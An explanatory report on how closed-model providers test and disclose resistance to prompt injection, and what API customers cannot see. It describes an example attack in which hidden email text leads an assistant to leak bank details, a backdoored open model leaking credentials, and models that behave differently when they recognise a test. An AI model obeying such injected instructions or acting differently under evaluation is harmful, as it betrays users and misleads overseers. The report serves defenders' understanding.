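# Building on a closed AI model without its security evaluations: what customers of model APIs are not told, and who carries the risk

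## What a developer rents, and what security information it would need

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay with the company that trained it. Other companies use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text over the internet to computers that run the model and receives text back, and the companies usually pay by volume. The company that trains the model and offers it this way is the model provider, and a company or person who builds an application on it is a downstream developer. Some developers use the model through a host, a company such as Amazon that serves the provider's model through its own cloud platform and API.

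Renting a large model spares the developer the cost of training and running one, but the developer cannot inspect this central component of its product. The provider has tested how well the model resists attack and publishes only part of the results.

The number of downstream developers plausibly runs into the millions. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told Google's investors that more than 9 million developers build with its models each month across its APIs and main developer products. The APIs alone handled about 22 billion tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one), up from 16 billion the previous quarter. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, said OpenAI's products reach 2.5 million businesses. A month earlier, OpenAI (2026) had reported more than two million, double the figure from the year before. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought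 in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. None of these figures isolates the firms that have built something on an API. OpenAI's covers all its products, including ChatGPT, and Google's includes developer tools as well as the API.

### One email, two calls

Suppose a firm builds an assistant for its shared mailbox on a closed model, which makes the firm the downstream developer. The assistant reads incoming email, searches the firm's files, and can send replies. Similar products are already on sale. One example is Dots, the agents OpenAI announced in September 2026. Shivam's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* reports that Dots work across email and Slack, draw on connected services, and let users require confirmation before certain actions.

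A supplier emails to ask when the firm will pay invoice 1182. The firm's application assembles a request containing the name of a model, the text of the email, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions ("you answer suppliers' questions; never disclose other suppliers' terms"). The request also describes two tools, one that searches the files and one that sends a reply. The application sends the request to the provider with a key that identifies the firm's account.

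The firm can't see most of what happens next. The provider may place its own instructions above the firm's. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a "chain of command" in which platform rules and developer instructions can both alter what happens to a user's text. A classifier, often a smaller model, may screen the request and block it or send it to a different model. A protection like this around the model is called a safeguard. A router picks the machine, and sometimes the version of the model, that will handle the request. The model then uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. Another classifier may check the output before it is returned.

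The model's first reply is a structured request to search the files for "invoice 1182". The model has no access to the files, so the application runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the provider. The second reply is a request to use the sending tool, with a message to the supplier saying that payment will go out on the 14th, which the application sends. Handling one routine email has taken two passes through the provider's layers, and the firm has no assurance that both went through the same safeguards or the same copy of the model.

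The firm controls what goes into the request and what its application does with the reply. Its view of the rest is poor:

| Layer | Who sets it | What the developer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tools, access to files | Downstream developer | All of it |
| Instructions above the developer's | Provider or host | Nothing, unless the provider publishes them |
| Safeguards on input and output | Provider or host, sometimes with settings for the developer | A refusal or an error, seldom the reason |
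| Routing | Provider or host | The model name that comes back with the reply |
| Serving set-up, such as a compressed copy of the weights | Provider or host | Speed and price |
| Weights | Provider | Nothing |

The provider also lacks information about the firm's system. Neumann and Singh point out that each party generally sees and controls only what it manages, and that typically nobody sees the whole. The provider knows its classifiers and weights, but it does not know what is in the firm's files or how far the sending tool reaches. It cannot have tested this email assistant, because the assistant did not exist when the provider ran its tests.

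That matters because the parts affect one another. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a rented classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis. The company then files a formal report, even though each component did roughly its job. The chatbot illustrates a conceptual argument, but the email assistant has the same structure. Suppose the firm's application converts formatted email to plain text before it sends the request. White type on a white background, which no human reader would notice, then reaches the model as ordinary words. A provider that tested its model on clean chat messages would have no reason to look for hidden text of this kind.

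### What an attacker does, and how testers count it

The white type can carry a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A stranger who has the firm's email address but no password can send a question about delivery times and add, in invisible letters, a line telling the assistant to search the files for bank details and include them in its reply. The attack can work because the model receives the firm's instructions, the stranger's email and the search results as a single sequence of tokens. Markers separate them, and training teaches the model to give the firm's instructions more weight, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

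Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user of a model tries to get it to produce something the provider forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. A model can resist jailbreaks well and still follow a command that a stranger hid in an email, so good results on jailbreak tests may not carry over to prompt injection.

A security evaluation tests how a model or application behaves when someone tries to make it act against the interests of its operator or users. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Providers report some of this work in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which they publish with a model to describe its tests and known limits.

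The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios for an email assistant, try ten attacks in each, and succeed in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 50% if each success came in a different scenario, but 5% if all the successes came in the same five. A developer who sees "5%" without the unit cannot tell whether attacks on the model succeeded in five scenarios or 50.

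An attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how fast this chance grows. An email that failed once will probably fail again, while an attacker who learns from failure does better.

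A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without any change to the customer's code. A chain of custody lets an outsider check whether the model the provider serves is the one the testers evaluated.

### Five things the firm would want to know

Before switching the assistant on, the firm has to decide whether the model resists injection well enough for the purpose, and what protections of its own to add. To decide, it would need to know what the testers attacked and how, what results they got, which configuration they tested, which weaknesses are still open, and what has changed since.

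The firm would first need to know how testers attacked the model, because the same model can look strong or weak depending on the attacker. Testers who replay a fixed list of old tricks will succeed less often than testers who adjust after each failure. The firm would also want to see tests in which attacks arrive by email and the model has a search tool and a sending tool. It would want to know what counted as a successful attack, because a model that only mentions the hidden instruction in its answer does less harm than one that calls the sending tool.

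An average result is of limited use without the number of attempts, the unit, and the worst cases. Even a perfect score needs its sample size, because if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A provider may therefore publish everything it measured in good faith, with sound statistics, and still overstate how safely the model will behave in the firm's mailbox.

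A developer also needs to know which configuration the provider tested, because an attack success rate applies to a particular snapshot of the model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. If the provider measured the rate with a classifier switched on, and the firm's requests do not pass through that classifier, the published rate is for a different product. A customer who buys access through a cloud host also has to ask whether the tests covered the host's version of the service or only the provider's own. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Whoever runs the model may also save computing power by using a copy with rounded-off weights, a technique known as quantization. A test on the original cannot show whether quantization changes the model's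 resistance to attack.

A list of unfixed weaknesses would probably be the most useful item for the firm's engineers, and also the one an attacker would most want. Suppose the provider's red team had found that the model often follows instructions in attached spreadsheets but rarely follows those in the body of an email. The overall rate at which the model follows such instructions would not show this difference. If the firm's engineers knew about it, they could remove much of the risk in an afternoon by stripping spreadsheets from incoming mail.

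All of this information goes out of date when the provider retrains the model, moves an alias to a newer snapshot, loosens a classifier that blocked too many legitimate requests, or learns of a new attack. The firm needs to hear about such changes in time to test again, and in enough detail to judge whether they affect an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

### What a buyer of ordinary software gets

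Much of this is routine for other kinds of software. The email assistant also relies on libraries, which are ready-made code for jobs such as opening attachments. A file in the project lists each library and usually its version. Public databases list known flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, so a program can check the project's libraries against them every night. When a library's maintainers release a corrected version, the developer installs it and can check the version number to confirm that it is in place.

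*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) maps the risks of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and the programs built on them. The researchers took known library flaws straight from a public database. They found no standard public record for models, so they searched user discussions for terms such as "security" and "adversarial attack" and sorted the results by hand. They found 1,229 issues for 8,862 libraries and 325 issues for 109,211 models. The gap is probably due to library flaws being recorded where others can find them, rather than to models being that much safer. Only 2,008 of the applications named the models they used. Hugging Face applications are not a sample of those that rent closed models, so these counts do not apply to closed models. But closed models very likely lack a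 standard record too, since outsiders can examine them even less.

Buyers of ordinary commercial software usually cannot read its source code either, and a firm that rents its accounting system online also gets silent updates. The larger difference is in the kind of flaw. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-3660, a hole in the machine-learning framework Keras that allowed attackers to inject code. A flaw like that has a location in the code, and a patch can close it. A model's susceptibility to prompt injection is spread across its weights, and retraining the model or adding a classifier lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, but seldom to zero. A firm can therefore get by with a version number for the library, but for the model it needs the rates before and after the change, measured in the same way.

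## Who holds the evaluation results, and why customers do not get them

Other organizations already have much of the information the mailbox firm wants. The provider's red team knows which attacks worked on the model, how often, and with which tools connected. Outside testers and governments know parts of this, usually under terms that prevent them from sharing it.

### Who has seen the results

The provider's own staff see the most, including the text of the attacks, the transcripts, and results for earlier versions of the model. Their employment contracts normally require them to keep this confidential, and the company decides what goes into the system card.

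Outside testers see less, and one of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has described its terms in detail. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to models and free tokens. METR mostly studies whether models could act dangerously on their own, rather than whether a stranger can hijack them by email, so its agreements are only a rough guide to what a security contractor would sign.

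METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model wrote. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues who know which company made it, and new staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff not to confirm that it lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. Staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Under rules like these, a tester who found a model easy to attack could not even hint at it to a customer about to build on that model.

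The right to publish has varied between evaluations, even with the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the METR review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the report. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and until they approved the use of that information, they could leave the study without anyone announcing it. METR also acknowledged that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies,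 which a developer choosing between two providers would want.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR is the only evaluator with this access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A contractor hired to attack one feature of a model would probably work on terms closer to SecureBio's than to METR's.

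Even when an evaluator has good access, the public may be left with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers when material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That is better than silence, but it would not help the mailbox firm much, because a verdict that a model "resists injection adequately" is of little use to a firm that cannot see what the tester considered adequate, or for which kind of application.

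An outsider who has read both the private and public versions of a document can at least say whether the public one is fair. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report it had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR (2025) was more favorable about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, judging the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Without METR's reviews, readers of either public report would have had no good way to tell whether it was fair.

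Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute has published results without naming the models. Customers can learn from these results how widely models differ, but not whether the model they use is among the weak ones. Anonymity is plausibly part of why companies cooperate.

In the United States, customers can't even see the criteria. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House had discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not plan to publish the details. The government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics objected that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. Semafor's columnist replied that the methods are too immature to leave much to hide, and that a government would want to keep knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities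 private. The second point is fair if the tests measure how much a model helps someone break into other people's systems. But the framework may not cover the different question of how easily a stranger can redirect an email assistant. The vetting would also apply only to the top products of US developers, and a firm that wants to answer supplier emails cheaply may well rent a smaller model.

Finally, regulators' access depends on the law. EU law gives authorities more rights to information about models than it gives customers.

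### How much reaches the public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to count what AI companies disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

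The mean score on the Index was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from changes to the test and to the companies scored. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time with scores between 14 and 32, and without them the mean would have been about 49.

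Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. No newer edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the scores describe practice around the flagship models of spring 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Individual companies may have improved or slipped since then.

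The mean matters less to a downstream developer than the indicators on testing:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those evaluations | 2 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those evaluations | 1 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
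| How well its mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 |

The four companies that reported risk evaluations at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not report any, and it did not name the outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks. A company could earn a point on this indicator without testing its model against prompt injection, because "risk" in the Index covers a broad range of harms. Fewer than four companies may therefore have published the kind of security results the mailbox firm needs.

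Companies earned an average of 75% of the points for what the Index calls downstream mitigations, but only 32% for the indicators on risks. Downstream mitigations include protections that a company provides or recommends to developers who build on its model. Developers are therefore more likely to learn which protections to add than how risky the model is without them.

### Whether the reasons hold up

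The best reason for providers to withhold evaluation results is that the results can help attackers. Researchers who find a vulnerability in ordinary software commonly tell its maker and wait for a patch before publishing, so customers can protect themselves by then. No such patch exists for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, so a published attack might keep working for a long time, and against many of the applications built on that model. Sharing the results only with customers would not keep them from attackers, because anyone can open an account, and a provider with millions of developers has to assume that some of them are attackers.

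Each additional holder of the results gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits. In May it saw attackers systematically probing its infrastructure, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. The damage was limited, but METR handles confidential information from several companies, so one successful theft could expose all of them.

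These are strong grounds for keeping the attacks secret, but much weaker grounds for withholding the success rates and test conditions. Suppose a provider reported that testers hid instructions in 200 emails and 200 spreadsheets. The model could search files and send mail, the provider's classifier was on, and the testers could revise each attack up to ten times. They counted an attack as successful only if the model sent private data to an outside address, which happened in 4 of the email scenarios and 60 of the spreadsheet scenarios. This report would contain no text that an attacker could paste into a message.

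Even if the provider withholds the breakdown, an attacker with an account can quickly discover that spreadsheets are a weak spot. If an attack works 2% of the time in an email and 30% of the time in a spreadsheet, 20 tries of each will produce, on average, fewer than one success by email and six by spreadsheet. Forty requests cost very little, though the provider might notice them and suspend the account. The mailbox firm could run the same comparison, but it would have to repeat it for calendar invitations, PDFs, images and everything else its assistant reads, while an attacker can stop at the first weak spot. Withholding the breakdown therefore probably hurts defenders more than attackers. A short delay makes sense, however, when the provider has just found a weakness and can soon reduce it.

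There is some evidence that companies see room for this. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level weakens security little, if at all. However, describing a protection is easier than publishing how often attackers got past it, so the two kinds of disclosure are only partly comparable.

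The argument for publishing a security evaluation does not extend to making it reproducible. The Index awards a point for a reproducible evaluation only if the company releases the code and the prompts. In a security evaluation the prompts are the attacks, so a provider can reasonably refuse to publish them. An outside tester could instead repeat the evaluation in private and vouch for the rate, provided the tester is free to report a bad result.

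Trade secrecy is a different kind of reason for withholding results. After METR's November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. His argument is plausible for evidence about what speeds up research. It hardly applies to an attack success rate, from which a competitor could learn how well a defence works but not how to build it. A classifier's training data would be worth protecting, but the mailbox firm does not need it.

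A provider may also fear looking bad beside a rival that publishes nothing. If one company reports that 12% of attacks succeed and another reports no figure, the first seems the riskier choice, even if the second company's true rate is 40%. Disclosures in the Index fit this worry. Nearly every company published the capability results that help sell a model, but fewer than a third published risk results at release. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to seek a high one.

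If customers treated silence as a bad sign, providers with good results would want to publish them. That only works if customers can compare the figures, and they often can't. One provider may count attempts while another counts scenarios, and one may allow a single try while the other allows a hundred. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem in research on whether humans could lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could verify, and the field has no settled methods of measurement. Security testers are somewhat better off, since they can check whether the assistant sent the bank details. The lack of a common measure is a good reason to publish the test conditions with the rate, rather than to withhold both. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop at all while outsiders have to rely on opaque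 judgment.

The time and money needed for disclosure explain less of the withholding than one might expect. One company that declined to take part in the Index told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Those that did take part had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, took part and finished second and third, while far richer companies disclosed less. For security results, the largest expense is the testing, which the provider has already paid for. Keeping the attacks out of a published account takes careful editing, but that seems a reason to publish a shorter account rather than none.

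Legal exposure is probably a stronger motive than companies admit. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could increase a company's liability and the likelihood of lawsuits from customers harmed by them. They also note that terms of use, which all 13 companies published, can help a company defend itself in court. This caution is rational for the provider but troubling for customers, because the results most likely to interest a plaintiff's lawyer are often the ones customers most need before launching a product. Even if a company keeps the results private, a court may order it to hand over internal documents.

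### Whether open weights would solve the problem

Whether a model is open or closed only partly explains how much its company discloses. The five companies in the Index whose flagship models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, outscored the eight closed ones on average. But the largest part of their lead came from indicators on topics such as training data and computing power, from which a developer can learn little about a model's resistance to attack. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most prominent open developers, finished in the bottom half, while Writer, whose model is closed, came second overall.

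The case against closedness is even weaker on the indicators closest to security. On risks, open developers earned 40% of the points on average and closed developers about 28%, but the open average falls to 25% without IBM, which earned every point. On mitigations, closed developers averaged 40% and open developers 32%. The groups are small, so a single company can shift an average a long way, but these results don't support the idea that a company that releases its weights will also release its test results.

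The type of customer may matter more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks more questions than an ordinary consumer would. But Amazon, the fourth company in this group, scored only 39, and one of the companies that refused to take part argued that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises.

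Open weights do change how much a developer can find out without the provider's help. If the mailbox firm downloaded a model, it could keep a fixed copy, attack it as often as it liked, and know that nobody had replaced it. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on the risks of such models, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises. They advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature first, to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. Testing alone can't confirm this, because it shows how a model behaves, not which model it is. A customer of a closed model never receives the file, so it can't check the signature.

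A firm that uses an open-weight model may have to supply the safeguards itself. Closed models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while developers often distribute open weights without them. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, all of which the firm would have to set up and keep current. It would also need to watch for tampering, since someone who fine-tunes or compresses a model can weaken its built-in protections without any visible loss of ability.

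Being able to inspect the weights is also of limited use, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. They warned that almost none of the checks companies run today would catch such a model. The signature check would expose a copy altered after publication, but not a flaw already present when the original developer signed the file. For a firm with no security staff, a closed model with safeguards it cannot examine may well be safer than an open one.

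## Reading the security results that providers publish

Suppose the mailbox firm rents a closed model and wants to know how often a stranger's email could take over its assistant. Unless it asks the provider for more, its best evidence is usually the system card. Some system cards are more than 200 pages long, with a handful of pages on prompt injection. The percentages on those pages depend so heavily on how the provider ran the test that they are nearly useless without the test conditions.

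### Three disclosures from spring 2026

The technology news site VentureBeat compared what the large providers had published about prompt injection by late spring 2026. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that 31.5% of attempts succeeded when the model was working in a web browser with its safeguards off, and 0.5% with them on. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score, 0.963, for attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Google wrote that Gemini 3 had become more resistant, but gave no rate.

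A hurried reader might subtract 0.963 from 1, get 3.7%, and rank GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.8 without safeguards and well behind it with them. Neither ranking holds up, because the two tests had so little in common:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Browser, with separate results for coding, desktop and other tool use | Connectors |
| Unit | Attempts and scenarios, reported separately | One score |
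| Tries | Ten in each of 129 environments | No breakdown |
| Attacker | Professional red-teamers | Attacks OpenAI already knew |
| Safeguards | Off and on | No comparison |
| Product or API | Anthropic's own browser products | No distinction |

The most important detail in a published security result is probably who or what attacked the model. A provider can train a model to resist attacks it already knows, so a high score against those mainly shows that the provider has fixed known weaknesses. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more successful skilled people looking for new weaknesses would have been against GPT-5.5.

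The score of 0.963 is lower than OpenAI's previous result, which was 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not present this as a step backwards, and a customer who saw only the 0.963 would probably think it was a good score.

Customers can't tell how resistant Gemini 3 is from Google's phrase "increased resistance", because it compares the model with earlier Gemini models whose resistance is also unknown. They can't judge resistance from descriptions of testing effort either. According to an earlier VentureBeat comparison, OpenAI's original GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers, but a customer needs to know what the testers managed to do.

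### How much the conditions matter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, makes it possible to see how far the conditions move the numbers, because the company put several models through the same three tests. These are some of the results with safeguards off and "thinking" on, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
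|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |

Mythos 5 looks excellent in the coding test but poor in the browser test. When Anthropic released the model, it reported the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. That was presumably true, but it would still have badly misled a firm building a browser agent. These results also matter to buyers of Fable 5, because Anthropic applies its Mythos 5 findings on prompt injection to that model.

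The unit a provider reports can change the impression just as much. In the coding test, fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded against Opus 5, yet attackers succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios because they had 200 tries at each. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Mythos 5 in the same test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance may well explain both changes, but a provider that wanted to advertise the safeguard could report only the first.

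Developers can often switch thinking off to save time and money, but doing so can make a model easier or harder to attack. Without thinking, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test and fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test. A firm therefore needs the figure for the mode it will run.

The mailbox firm should also check which kind of injection the figure covers. OpenAI reports separately on "direct" attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" ones, in which the instructions arrive in an email, a web page or other outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 on direct attacks and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. Because the firm's users are its own staff, its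 concern is indirect attacks, and a near-perfect score on direct ones is almost irrelevant to it.

The difficulty of a test with an "adaptive" attacker depends partly on what the attacker practised on. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test is Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. Shade practised on earlier models and then attacked the newer ones in the same 40 scenarios. It would probably have done better if it had practised on Opus 5 itself, so some of the improvement over older models may come from using attacks developed against those models. In the desktop test, the attacker could practise directly on the test cases. Anthropic's earlier cards also included a live contest in which people attacked the newest model for a reward, but the company was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

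OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) raises a similar doubt. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. In those tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's benchmark, failures fell only about threefold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The two tests count success differently, so these drops are not directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if a model learns to resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists others.

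The published rates may also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its testers get many attempts and can tune their attacks to the scenario, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and risk detection each time they try. This argument is reasonable for an unusual application but weaker for an assistant that answers supplier emails, because many such assistants are similar. An attacker can build an imitation of the firm's assistant on the same model and practise on it without contacting the firm.

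### Why repeated attempts do not follow the simple formula

If tries were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, 4.7% of the time on the first try. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate was slightly lower after ten tries, at 33.6%, and much lower after a hundred, at 63%.

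The same thing happens in other tests:

| Model and test | One try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

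The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If no attack could succeed in 37% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5, and each try had a 7.5% chance in the other 63%, the average success rate for a single try would be 4.7%. An attacker would have succeeded in 34% of all scenarios after ten tries and in 63% after a hundred, which is very close to what the testers found. Other mixtures would fit as well, and an attacker who fails 100 times in a scenario may still succeed on the 101st try. But any explanation has to include some scenarios that are much harder than others.

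As *p* grows, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ rises steeply at first and then flattens. Averaging it over a mixture of easy and hard scenarios therefore gives a lower result than applying it to the average *p*. Once an attacker has broken an easy scenario, breaking it again adds nothing to the count, and further tries at an immune scenario all fail.

The VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6 gives a breach rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt. That equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's desktop test for Opus 5 has 14 scenarios, so attackers most likely broke 11 of the scenarios and never broke the other three. If so, 78.6% is not the risk that each customer runs. A customer would be in serious trouble if its application resembled one of the 11, but might be quite safe if it resembled one of the other three.

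Opus 5 in a browser is a more extreme case. Its rate of 3.70% comes to about 48 successes in 1,290 attempts, all in 11 of the 129 environments, where more than 40% of attempts worked. Hardly any customer faces a risk of 3.70%. A developer would most like to know what those 11 environments had in common, but the card does not identify it.

Attackers benefit from this unevenness when they can choose their targets. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand firms doesn't need to know which of them have built a weak assistant.

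### Whether the safeguards reach API customers

A developer using Opus 4.8 through the API needed to know whether 31.5% or 0.5% better described their own application. Anthropic's descriptions suggest the higher figure for API customers, because they present the safeguards as parts of the company's own products. One safeguard, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The browser tests ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent product, which always runs with probes in normal use. Anthropic removed them only to measure the model without them.

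In its account of these tests, Anthropic does not promise the same protection to software that calls the model through the API. VentureBeat tells buyers outright that the API version comes without the safeguards behind the 0.5%, and advises them to get written confirmation of which number applies to their integration. Without that confirmation, it is prudent to assume that the figure without safeguards applies. Near the front of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. That statement could mislead readers here, because Anthropic does specify otherwise in the prompt-injection tables, where the column headings show which figures include safeguards.

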